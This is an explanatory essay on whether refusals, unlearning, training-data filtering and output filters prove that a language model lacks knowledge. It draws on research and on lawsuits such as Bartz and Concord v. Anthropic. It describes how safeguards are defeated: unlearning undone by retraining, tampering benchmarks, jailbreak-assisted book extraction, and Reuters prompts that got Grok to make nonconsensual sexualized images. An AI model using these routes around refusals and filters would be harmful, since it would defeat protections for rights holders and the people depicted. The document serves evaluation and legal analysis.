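When a chatbot replies "I can't help with that", it may lack the information, or its developer may have trained it to withhold the information. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases using matched questions. For example, one question might ask for the phone number of an invented person, which no model could know, and the other for the number of a real person, which the model should not give out. In six models with 7 to 9 billion weights, both kinds of refusal shifted the model's internal activity in largely the same direction. A classifier trained on this activity to spot safety refusals also spotted refusals for lack of knowledge with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy. A classifier trained on refusals for lack of knowledge spotted safety refusals with only 58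 to 63 per cent accuracy, not much better than guessing. The two kinds of refusal therefore differ inside the model, but an expert who sees only the reply cannot tell them apart.

A safety refusal is evidence of how a model tends to respond to such requests, but the model may still be able to answer them.

### What refusal training changes

To teach a model to refuse, developers show it harmful requests paired with refusals, sometimes alongside a harmful answer marked as worse. The training program goes through the refusal token by token and adjusts the weights more where the model predicted badly. If the model gave the correct token a probability $p$, the push on that token's score is proportional to

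$$1 - p.$$

If a model gives the opening word of a refusal a probability of 2 per cent, the training push on that word is 0.98, or one minus the probability. Once the refusal has begun, the rest is easier to predict. A later word that already has a probability of 95 per cent gets a push of only 0.05. Training therefore changes the opening words most and leaves later text close to what the original model would have written.

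In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for two common training methods, assuming the model becomes almost certain of the later words. When they tested two Llama models on 256 harmful instructions, the probability of the next word rose sharply after the first few positions but stayed well short of certainty, so the tendency is real but weaker than in the proof.

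*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) named the pattern "shallow safety alignment", and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models that way. Its proposed remedy spreads the change over an assessment of the request that the model writes before answering. This may make refusals harder to overcome, but it does not remove the knowledge the model would use to answer.

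Retraining can also remove a model's refusals without removing the information it needs to recognise harmful requests. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), researchers retrained three code-writing models on harmful examples until they complied with most harmful requests. Simple classifiers reading the models' internal activity could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, scoring above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

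### Unlearning, and attempts to reverse it

Unlearning is further training meant to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. One widely used method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity on text about the unwanted subject and tries to leave its activity on other text unchanged.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama model and then tried to bring the knowledge back. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous itself. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. The table gives results for the original model and four of the methods:

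| Model | Correct answers after unlearning | After the best attempt using prompts | After the best attempt that altered the model | Quality of written answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

An expert who tested the second method, representation rerouting, only with prompts would have seen a score close to chance and might have testified that the knowledge was gone. Altering the model restored most of it. Che and colleagues report that as few as 16 steps of retraining could undo leading methods. Only TAR resisted, and the TAR model's writing was often not fluent. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a newer Llama model. After modest retraining, the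 versions treated with two of the methods regained 27 and 30 percentage points, while those that regained little had also lost their general abilities. If a developer claims that its unlearning resists retraining, a court should therefore ask whether the model has kept its general abilities.

A developer could object that retraining on biology papers may simply teach the model biology again. Researchers can check this by retraining on something other than the erased material. *Erase or Hide* (2025) retrained unlearned models on 10 or 30 per cent of the erased items and tested them on the rest, which also came back substantially. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), retraining on biology restored erased knowledge of computer security. Biology texts do not teach hacking, so that knowledge must have survived. The cleanest comparison is with a model that never saw the material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning*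 (2026) points out that harmless retraining should not elicit the material from such a model, but tends to do so from an unlearned one.

Some methods resist retraining better. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) presents a method that kept the model's score below 40 per cent after five rounds of retraining on similar material. Guessing scores 35 per cent on that test, and scores under most rival methods rose to about 50. *BLADE* (2026) beat seven other methods on a test of forgetting, but its results still worsened after one round of retraining. Because that round used the deleted material itself, the result does not show whether the model had kept the knowledge or learned it again.

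Unlearning can also succeed at a narrower task. In experiments in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), it cut exact copying of training passages from a near-perfect rate to zero. But EU copyright law can also protect plot and character, and a count of exact matches reveals little about whether a model still copies those. Erased knowledge can be restored in image generators as well as in language models. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) describes restoring an erased concept, such as a parachute, with only a few images.

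### Leaving the material out of the training data

A developer can also remove material before training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on either ordinary or filtered data. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect biology words, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models kept their general abilities but scored no better than chance on a version of the biology test that did not show the answer options side by side.

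O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best earlier safeguards. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text was even more telling. It quickly undid representation rerouting ("circuit breaking" in the paper) but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, as one would expect if those models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

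Their work also exposed a flaw in the original test. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46 per cent right, so a score well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing need not show any knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Even allowing for this flaw, most of the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested failed, because models treated with seven of the eight returned to scores between 57 and 71 per cent.

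The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt, and they did well when the researchers included a paper's abstract with each question. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no defence withstood retraining combined with supplied text. So a developer that connects a filtered model to a search engine cannot rely on the filtering as evidence of what the whole product will say. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the extra danger is limited because a user with the search engine could find the same text without the model.

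They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker, and that better attacks might recover more. Good training material may be harder to obtain, since WMDP, the wider collection of tests and texts that includes the biology questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce. The models were small, handled only text and could not compete with the best open models of their size.

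Other experiments give mixed results on how long the effects of filtering last. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. To catch up, it needed 13 times as much medical text as a model treated with RMU. A model filtered by removing whole documents, the approach in *Deep Ignorance*, needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model.

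*DETER* (2026) reports that a filtered model matched an unfiltered one on medical text after 100,000 tokens of retraining, or about 74,000 words. Adding training that suppressed medical text raised this to 2.09 million tokens. These figures are based on how well the model predicts medical prose, which depends on vocabulary and style as well as facts, so the model might regain useful medical knowledge more slowly.

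Skills are especially hard to keep out of a model because it can build them partly from related material. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), researchers filtered the programming language Rust out of a model's training data, though 259,000 tokens of it remained. Only 17.6 per cent of the model's Rust programs compiled, meaning that they were valid enough to run, against 44.7 per cent for an unfiltered model. The researchers then trained both models on another 500 million tokens of ordinary, unfiltered data, and the filtered model's rate rose to 37.4 per cent, against 41.1 per cent for the unfiltered model. At three points in the comparison, the filtered model reached the same accuracy as the unfiltered model after reading only 13 to 28 per cent as much Rust.

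A model cannot work out the exact wording of a novel from general reading, so leaving a book out of the training data is stronger evidence that the model lacks the text than leaving out a subject is that it lacks a skill. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as using toxic language. Quotations and stray copies of a book can still slip through. Phi 4 reproduced famous quotations although its developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books.

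### Absence does not guarantee slow recovery

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the *Deep Ignorance* result. They changed the filtered model's weights in a way that left its answers the same but altered how quickly it learned. After 293 steps of retraining, the changed model answered 69.3 per cent of the retraining questions correctly, compared with 58.5 per cent for the filtered model as released and 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered one. They conclude that the apparent resistance came from how the weights were arranged.

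That conclusion seems too strong. On questions kept out of the retraining, the changed model scored 54 per cent and the unfiltered model 60, and each figure is an average of only three runs, which varied by several points. Filtering may still give a smaller advantage. Rosati and colleagues say they have shown a limit on what filtering can certify, not that filtering is useless.

Their theoretical argument is more secure, and one example needs only a single weight. A model multiplies its input $x$, which is either 1 or −1, by a weight $a$, and the correct answer is always $x$. If $a = 0$, the model answers 0 to everything, so its answers contain no information about the correct one. Its error on every example is

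$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2,$$

and one training step of size 1 moves $a$ from 0 to 1, after which every answer is right. A model can therefore lack something completely and still be one step away from having it. An expert who has good evidence of absence needs separate evidence to say that nobody can feasibly add the missing ability.

### A taxonomy that counts refusal as inability

Safety engineers sometimes treat a refusal as a lack of ability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) draws on 112 studies to classify the claims and arguments in safety cases. It divides limits on a system's capability into controls, such as cutting off network access, and intrinsic limits, which come from the model itself and are supposed to make unsafe actions "inherently infeasible". It counts refusal through a filter as a control, but groups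 refusal learned in training with missing knowledge as an intrinsic limit.

In their sample argument, Lee and colleagues state that a system is incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and then that training enforces refusal "across tested scenarios". The second statement does not support the first. The code-writing models complied after retraining, so their earlier refusal was not an inability that survives any modification. Lee and colleagues also class the argument as deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, but a set of tested scenarios can support only a generalisation.

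The taxonomy correctly places trained refusals in the model's weights and filters outside them, so a person who downloads the weights gets the refusal training but not the developer's filter. Lee and colleagues describe their categories as overlapping, and they expect developers to back such claims by inspecting the mechanism or testing it against attacks. Their example of an argument from controls lists the assumptions that nobody will modify the system to use its harmful capabilities and that nobody will steal the weights. An argument from refusal needs the same assumptions.

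Dassanayake and colleagues separate what a model could do from what it would try to do, and refusal fits better in their scheme than in the taxonomy. This matters in court because an expert who followed the taxonomy could report that a model is incapable of a task when it had only declined to do it in tests.

### How much one jailbreak proves

A single jailbreak that produces a correct answer refutes the claim that no input can get the forbidden answer from that version of the model. An incorrect answer would show that the model did not refuse, but not that it had the knowledge. Rathi and Radford's filtered models, for example, sometimes produced fluent medical advice that was entirely false, such as a warning that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer.

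The same jailbreak reveals little about how often ordinary users succeed, because the tester went looking for it. If a share $w$ of conversations uses the jailbreak and it works with probability $s$, it adds

$$w \times s$$

to the overall rate of harmful answers. Suppose it works nine times in ten. If one conversation in 100,000 uses it, it adds nine harmful answers per million conversations. If only the tester knows it, it adds almost nothing. The figure can change quickly once someone publishes the jailbreak, so an expert should say when she estimated $w$.

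If a jailbreak disproves an expert's claim that a model cannot do something, blocking that one input does not make the claim true. The UK's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But a jailbreak is weak evidence for a person who says a chatbot harmed her in an ordinary conversation, because she did not use one.

### Why releasing the weights matters

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, change the safeguards and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies, and anyone with suitable equipment can retrain the model. A claim that a model cannot do something may therefore be true while the company hosts it but no longer true after the weights are published.

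*TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering and found the defences largely unsuccessful. Developers seldom report such tests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer reported testing it with hostile retraining before release.

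Retraining done without harmful intent can also weaken a model's safeguards, as O'Brien and colleagues note. Companies, for example, routinely adapt open models to their own documents. The problem also affects closed models, because some developers let customers retrain them and their weights can leak.

In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria attributed Llama's failure to repeat protected text to Meta's further training. That training could explain, at most, how Llama behaved in the form Meta released. Retraining would recover almost nothing from most of the plaintiffs' books, which Llama had barely memorized, but it could recover much more from a book the model had memorized.

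### What an expert could say in court

The three interventions support different testimony, even if the model fails every prompt in all three cases:

| Intervention | Testimony that good evidence could support | Testimony that would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | "This version declined 98 per cent of requests like these." | "The model does not know the answer." |
| Unlearning | "Prompts no longer produced the information, and this much retraining did not restore it." | "The information is no longer in the model." |
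| Leaving the material out | "We removed these documents before training, and our filter missed this share of a known sample." | "Nobody can get the model to do this." |

Refusal training helps a developer most when the legal question is whether it took reasonable care. The training shows that the developer foresaw a danger and acted on it, though a court should also ask whether the developer tested the refusals on realistic requests and responded to failures. If the developer released the weights, a claimant could ask why it relied on refusals that others could remove. The claimant could point to *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering the training data took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. The developer could answer that filtering also removes useful science, and that an existing model would have to be retrained from scratch.

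Refusal training can also explain why harmful answers are rare in ordinary use, but only a sample of real conversations can show that they are rare. A high refusal rate on a list of blunt requests is poor evidence of this, because users often phrase their requests differently.

Refusals are almost no help to a developer when a legal question depends on what the model's weights contain. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop storing song lyrics in its models, and a model that refuses to print the lyrics may still store them. Similarly, European data protection law considers the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data, and if the public can download a model, those means may include retraining it. A developer that relied on unlearning to comply with either law should have to show what happened when someone tried to reverse the unlearning, preferably alongside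 results from a control model that was never trained on the lyrics or the personal data.

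## Output filters

An output filter checks only what a model produces and, unlike refusal training, does not change the model's weights. When the filter finds something forbidden, the system can withhold the answer, show an error message or have the model try again. If a claim that the model cannot do something relies on a filter, the claim can be no more reliable than the filter.

Every filter misses some material it should stop and blocks some it should let through. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

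### How a filter decides what to block

The simplest filter, exact matching, compares the output with a stored collection of protected texts and blocks any run of, say, 50 consecutive words that appears in one of them. Original writing almost never triggers it, because such long matches seldom occur by chance. Its wrongful blocks mostly involve text the user may legitimately want, such as a famous speech or a contract the user pasted in for proofreading. It misses altered copies and any work that is not in the collection.

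Suppose a model prints 1,000 words of a novel but gets every fiftieth word wrong. No run of correct words is longer than 49, so the filter lets the whole passage through, although 98 per cent of the words are correct. A limit of 20 words would catch this copy, but it would also block ordinary quotations more often.

Models produce altered copies even when nobody asks for them. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model generates version $i$ of a passage, and $m_i$ is the probability that the filter misses that version, the user receives some recognisable copy with probability

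$$\sum_i p_i m_i.$$

In the example from *The Great Gatsby* discussed earlier, a Llama model gave the exact text a probability of 14.3 per cent and two slightly different versions 14.8 and 6.7 per cent. A perfect exact-match filter reduces $m$ to zero for the exact text but leaves it at one for the other two versions. The chance of a recognisable copy falls from at least 35.8 per cent to at least 21.5 per cent. If the system has the model try again after each block, the chance rises to about 25 per cent. *Preventing verbatim memorization in language models gives a false sense of privacy* (Daphne Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that stopped all verbatim copying but still let training data leak in altered form.

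Near matching tolerates small differences. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a form of it in *Extracting books from production language models* to measure how much of a book a chatbot had reproduced. Their software finds identical runs of words, joins runs that are no more than two words apart, and discards anything still shorter than 20 words. It then joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. It would recognise the altered novel passage as a single copy with 980 matching words. But it would find nothing in a long passage that alternated 15 correct words with three wrong ones, although five-sixths of the words would be copied. The researchers chose strict settings to avoid false claims of extraction. A developer could use looser settings to catch more copies, but they would also block more innocent text.

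A classifier is a separate model, trained on labelled examples, that scores how likely an output is to break a rule. The system blocks everything above a chosen score. Because a classifier needs no original for comparison, it can catch a paraphrase or a forbidden image that nobody has seen before, but its errors are harder to predict.

Suppose 100 of every 10 million outputs break the rule, and the filter catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly blocking one harmless output in 1,000. It lets five forbidden outputs through and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones, so 99 per cent of its blocks are mistakes. Users will complain about the mistaken blocks, giving the developer a reason to raise the score needed for a block and accept more misses. An expert who reports only that the filter "catches 95 per cent" has left out the rate of wrongly blocked outputs, which may soon lead the developer to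 change the setting.

### An unchallenged filter in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books, some of them from pirate sites, and using them to train the models behind Claude. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, June 2025) assumed, as the authors contended, that each trained model had memorized their works almost verbatim, and said the model could have recited them if asked. But Claude's users never dealt with the model alone, the order explained, because other software filtered what went in and what came out. As a result, Alsup wrote, the authors did not allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy or ever would.

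For both points Alsup cited the same report, by the authors' own expert. He was less consistent about what the absence of infringing copies meant. He first noted that allegations of infringing copies were "simply not part of" the complaint or the record. A few pages later he wrote that the record "shows the opposite" and that Anthropic had added the software "to ensure that no infringing output ever reached the users". The first statement describes what the authors chose to argue, but the second is a claim about how well the filter works, and Alsup cites no test or error rate to support it. The authors had little reason to ask for either, since they were challenging the training and not the outputs.

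The filter still helped Anthropic. Alsup compared it to Google's limits on the snippets that Google Books users could see, and he held that training the models was fair use even if they contained copies. He added that the "Authors would have a different case" if users had received infringing outputs. His ruling is useful precedent on the legal effect of a working filter, but it is weak evidence that Claude's filter worked.

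### Guardrails as evidence of knowledge in *Concord v. Anthropic*

Music publishers are pursuing that different case in the same court. Concord, Universal and others sued Anthropic over song lyrics in October 2023, originally in Tennessee, and the case now covers 499 works. Much of it concerns "guardrails", a loose term for filters, refusals and other safeguards.

Anthropic agreed to a partial injunction in a lawsuit brought by music publishers, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The court approved the agreement in January 2025, and it required the company to maintain guardrails meant to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*. The publishers also asked the court to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics while the case continued. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v.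 Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025 because she found the request too broad and the publishers' harm not irreparable.

She also dismissed the claim of contributory infringement, which makes a company liable for knowingly helping others to infringe. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that the publishers had not shown that users infringed or that Anthropic knew about it. The publishers then rewrote their complaint and used the guardrails to fill the gap. They alleged that Anthropic

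- adopted guardrails because it had detected specific cases of Claude producing their lyrics;
- collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, including copied lyrics, to improve the guardrails;
- received a notice each time a user's request for the lyrics triggered them;
- studied how users tried to avoid the guardrails and when the guardrails failed.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (6 October 2025), Judge Lee held that these allegations were enough to infer that Anthropic knew of specific infringements. A judge must accept a complaint's factual allegations at that stage, so she did not decide whether they were true, and Anthropic maintains that they are "not true". The allegations may never be tested. *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog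 ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that the publishers later tried to withdraw both of their claims that Anthropic helped users infringe or profited from their infringement.

An output filter is evidence that a product does not produce certain output, but also that the underlying model can, since a developer has no need to block what its model could never produce. The filter alone is weak evidence of the model's ability, because it shows only that the developer thought the output possible, and a cautious company might filter for books its model never memorized. A record of blocked requests shows only what users asked for. A record of blocked *answers* is much stronger evidence, because each correct block means the model generated the forbidden text. A developer that cites its filter's success in court should expect the other side to ask for those records.

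Developers could reasonably object that this punishes them for taking care. American evidence law addresses a similar problem in Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which bars a party from using precautions taken after an injury, such as the repair of a broken step, to prove negligence, culpable conduct or a defect. The party may use them for some other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the opponent disputes it. The rule might exclude evidence of a filter added after the alleged copying if a claimant offered it to prove fault, but it seems less likely to exclude the filter's records if the claimant offers them to show what the weights contain.

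The publishers have made two claims about Anthropic's guardrails. To prove knowledge, they alleged that Anthropic had "limited guardrails" before the lawsuit. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in March, has a heading that calls the adoption of copyright guardrails "after-the-fact", and PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) summarises the publishers' position as saying that Anthropic added such guardrails only after they sued. The two claims are compatible if the early guardrails were weak and Anthropic strengthened them later. In that case, each output the publishers offer as evidence of copying has to be matched to the guardrails in force on the day it was generated.

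The publishers say that their investigators asked Claude directly for the lyrics and received verbatim or nearly verbatim copies for all 499 works. They also say that Claude reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of less direct requests. They argue that copies delivered to their own investigators count as infringement. If so, a later filter may prevent new infringements but cannot undo those. The investigators' results are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary users received lyrics.

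Lee heard argument on 21 October 2026. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she seemed open to Anthropic's fair use defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify, but wondered how to "slice and dice" the case. At another hearing on 30 October, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue. Her difficulty is partly one of evidence. A full copy made before the guardrails were in place, a copy that got past them and a new song in a similar style raise different legal questions, and a text-matching filter is relevant mainly to the first two. A table listing each output's date, Claude version, prompt type and the guardrails then in use would give her much of the answer.

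On 4 November Lee's court also dismissed publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive over more than 20,000 other songs, but let the publishers amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

### Books extracted from four commercial products

Alsup's statement that the software ensured that no infringing output reached users was soon put under pressure. From mid-August to mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They supplied only a short opening from each book and asked for the rest. They then measured what share of the book came back, in order, in nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

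| Product | Share of the book | Longest passage | Cost of the main run | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984* and of two out-of-copyright books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most other attempts recovered no more than 10 per cent of a book. The method failed on all four products for one novel, *The Duchess War*, and for the negative control, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the developers had trained the models.

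A small percentage of a book can be thousands of words. The 4 per cent from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, and Grok's 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* was about 3,700. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first Harry Potter chapter, but a more intensive procedure, which used more text from the books, recovered more. The stopping point therefore reflected the product's safeguards under one method, not the limit of what the model had memorized. All four products also generated thousands of words that reused characters and plots without copying the wording. A filter that compares wording would pass such text, although copyright can protect more than wording. The researchers did not study this text systematically.

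The results cannot be used to rank the products. Ahmed and colleagues adjusted their settings for each product and mostly reported the single best run. They also chose most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, so the results do not represent typical books. They tested the products through the companies' developer interfaces, which may have different filters from the consumer websites.

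The result most relevant to *Bartz* is the one for Claude, which was tested in a version from February 2025, four months before the ruling. The experiment refutes any general claim that Claude's safeguards ensured that no user could obtain a copyrighted book. It does not refute what Alsup found on the record before him, because it required a jailbreak and did not involve the *Bartz* authors' books. Anthropic could fairly reply that few people would spend $120 and break a safeguard to get a novel they could buy for much less. Google and xAI, which makes Grok, could not make that argument about a run that cost less than $10 and needed no jailbreak, though buying the book would still be easier.

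The researchers warned the four companies on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the warning. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's own interface. On 9 December, when the 90-day waiting period ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four companies have released newer models since then, and these results do not show whether the newer products' filters are better. An expert in a lawsuit about events in 2025 also cannot rely on repeating the test on a current product. She would need the old model and the old filter, and the company may be the only one that kept them.

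### Grok and the images X said it had blocked

Image filters raise the same problem of scope. In January 2026, after users had posted large numbers of sexualized images of real people made with Grok on the social network X, X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X said the restriction also applied to paying users.

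Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok. They found that its public account on X now produced fewer such images, but the Grok chatbot still produced them, even when warned that the person had not consented. The chatbot complied with 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. The fall from 82 to 67 per cent may reflect better safeguards, but with so few prompts it could also be chance. The reporters wrote the prompts to probe the limits, so neither figure measures how often ordinary users succeeded.

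X's announcement and the Reuters results can both be accurate, because the announcement concerned the Grok *account* and the failures occurred in the chatbot. Many readers would still have understood X to mean that Grok could no longer make the images. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, and the European Commission both opened investigations in January, but opening an investigation is not a finding that the restrictions failed.

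### The reach of a finding about a filter

Because a filter is separate software, an expert can test it without waiting for the model to produce prohibited text. She can feed it 1,000 exact passages, 1,000 with a few words changed, 1,000 paraphrases and 1,000 innocent quotations, and report the errors for each group. If it misses none of the exact passages, the rule of three puts its miss rate for similar passages below about 0.3 per cent. That figure does not apply to paraphrases or passages with changed words. She should also test the whole product, since even a filter that works perfectly in the laboratory blocks nothing in versions of the service that the company has not connected it to.

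Such tests let a court find that a named product blocked certain outputs during a stated period. The finding should identify the model version, the filter's settings, and whether the service was a website, an app or a developer interface. A company can change a filter in minutes, so a test in March is weak evidence about September unless the company shows that it kept the same filter. An agreement like the one in *Concord* gives the other side some assurance of this, though it does not prove that the filter works.

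None of this evidence supports a finding that the weights lack the blocked material. The same weights may run inside the company without the filter, be supplied to another business under different terms, or leak. Evidence from before a filter existed, such as OpenAI's older chat logs in the New York litigation, may reveal more about the model than any test of the filtered product. If the dispute is about what the model contains, the expert has to test the model with the filter switched off.

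## When evidence that a model can do something is wrong

A model with its filter off may print a paragraph from a novel, and the authors' expert may offer it as proof that the weights contain the book. If the expert is wrong, it is usually because the prompt gave the model the answer, the match was too short to rule out chance, or whoever graded the output misread it.

The crudest way to leak the answer is to quote a passage in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. Cooper and colleagues did this with a chat version of OLMo 2 32B, using 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in it. The model repeated both sets equally often, so its success showed nothing about memorization. Leaks in a lawsuit will be harder to spot. A chatbot with web search may copy an article it has just fetched, and a long conversation may include a page that the user pasted in earlier. Such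 outputs show that the product can deliver the text, but they don't show that the model's weights contain it.

Chance matches with published text are common because a model that writes fluent English will often use the same stock phrases as human authors. Grading errors matter most outside copyright. A chatbot's recipe for a poison may convince a lawyer but be chemically useless, and the phone number it gives for a real person may be invented.

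### Testing on text the model has never seen

An expert can measure leaks and chance matches with a negative control. For a memorization test, this means running the same procedure on text written after the model's training ended, where any success is a false positive.

One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues tried it on Llama 2 13B with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", and found a shorter prompt that produced it. They also found one for a sentence of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model was trained. Llama may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this method cannot show that it did.

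They also tested how the length of the required match affects the results. They gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the training ended. When they required a match of only ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the later ones, which were counted as false positives. At 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent. The 0.04 per cent came from a single match, and that passage turned out to be in the training data.

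An expert can turn such a comparison into a probability. She scores the disputed passage and $N$ control passages by how likely the model is to produce each, and calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N + 1}.$$

If one control out of 999 scores as high as the disputed passage, the result is 2 in 1,000, or 0.2 per cent. With only 19 controls, the lowest possible result is 1 in 20, so an expert cannot claim a false-positive rate below 5 per cent, however striking the match. The rate applies to each passage separately, so if she tests 10,000 passages from a novel at the 1 per cent level, she should expect about 100 false positives even if the model memorized none of it.

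Good controls take work to find. Cooper and colleagues paired each book with a later one by the same author. The control for *The Hunger Games* was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", a poem that Llama had almost certainly been trained on. They removed the quotations, since leaving them in would have made memorization harder to prove and so favoured the developer. Other works have no close control. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so an expert can use other recent mysteries, provided she says that the comparison is looser.

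Controls can also undermine an accusation that a model memorized a book. *Killer Instinct* was in Llama's training data, but only one of its passages scored higher than every passage in its control, so the comparison gave practically no evidence that Llama had memorized the book.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

The lack of such a control is at the centre of a dispute over a paper that authors may want to cite in court. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested 81 copyrighted books on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Their procedure had five steps:

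1. Split each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and have GPT-4o summarise each in about half the length, keeping the original order.
2. Retrain each model to expand summaries into full text, using books other than the one under test. For 30 test books these were other works by the same author, and for the remaining 51 they were books by Haruki Murakami.
3. Give the retrained model the summaries of the test book and collect 100 outputs per excerpt.
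4. Mark every word of the book that lies in a run of at least five words also found in one of the outputs, after removing any five-word runs that appear in the prompt.
5. Report the share of marked words as the book's coverage.

Coverage reached 85 to 90 per cent for some books, and the longest unbroken passage ran to more than 460 words. Liu and colleagues conclude that the weights store copies of the books, and that the safeguards that courts have relied on in fair use cases can fail.

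In September 2026 Cooper published a critique, explaining that people involved in current or possible lawsuits had asked about citing the paper. Cooper accepts that retraining can reveal memorized text and that the long passages are genuine extraction, but objects to the coverage figure.

Cooper first objects that five words are far too few, since researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Pooling the outputs makes this worse, because a book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, roughly 100 times as much text as the book itself. If a phrase such as "two cups on the table" appears in one output, the method marks it everywhere it occurs in the book. There were 243 scores, each for one retrained model on one book. In 24 of them, coverage was between 20 and 51 per cent even though no output contained more than 20 consecutive words from its own excerpt.

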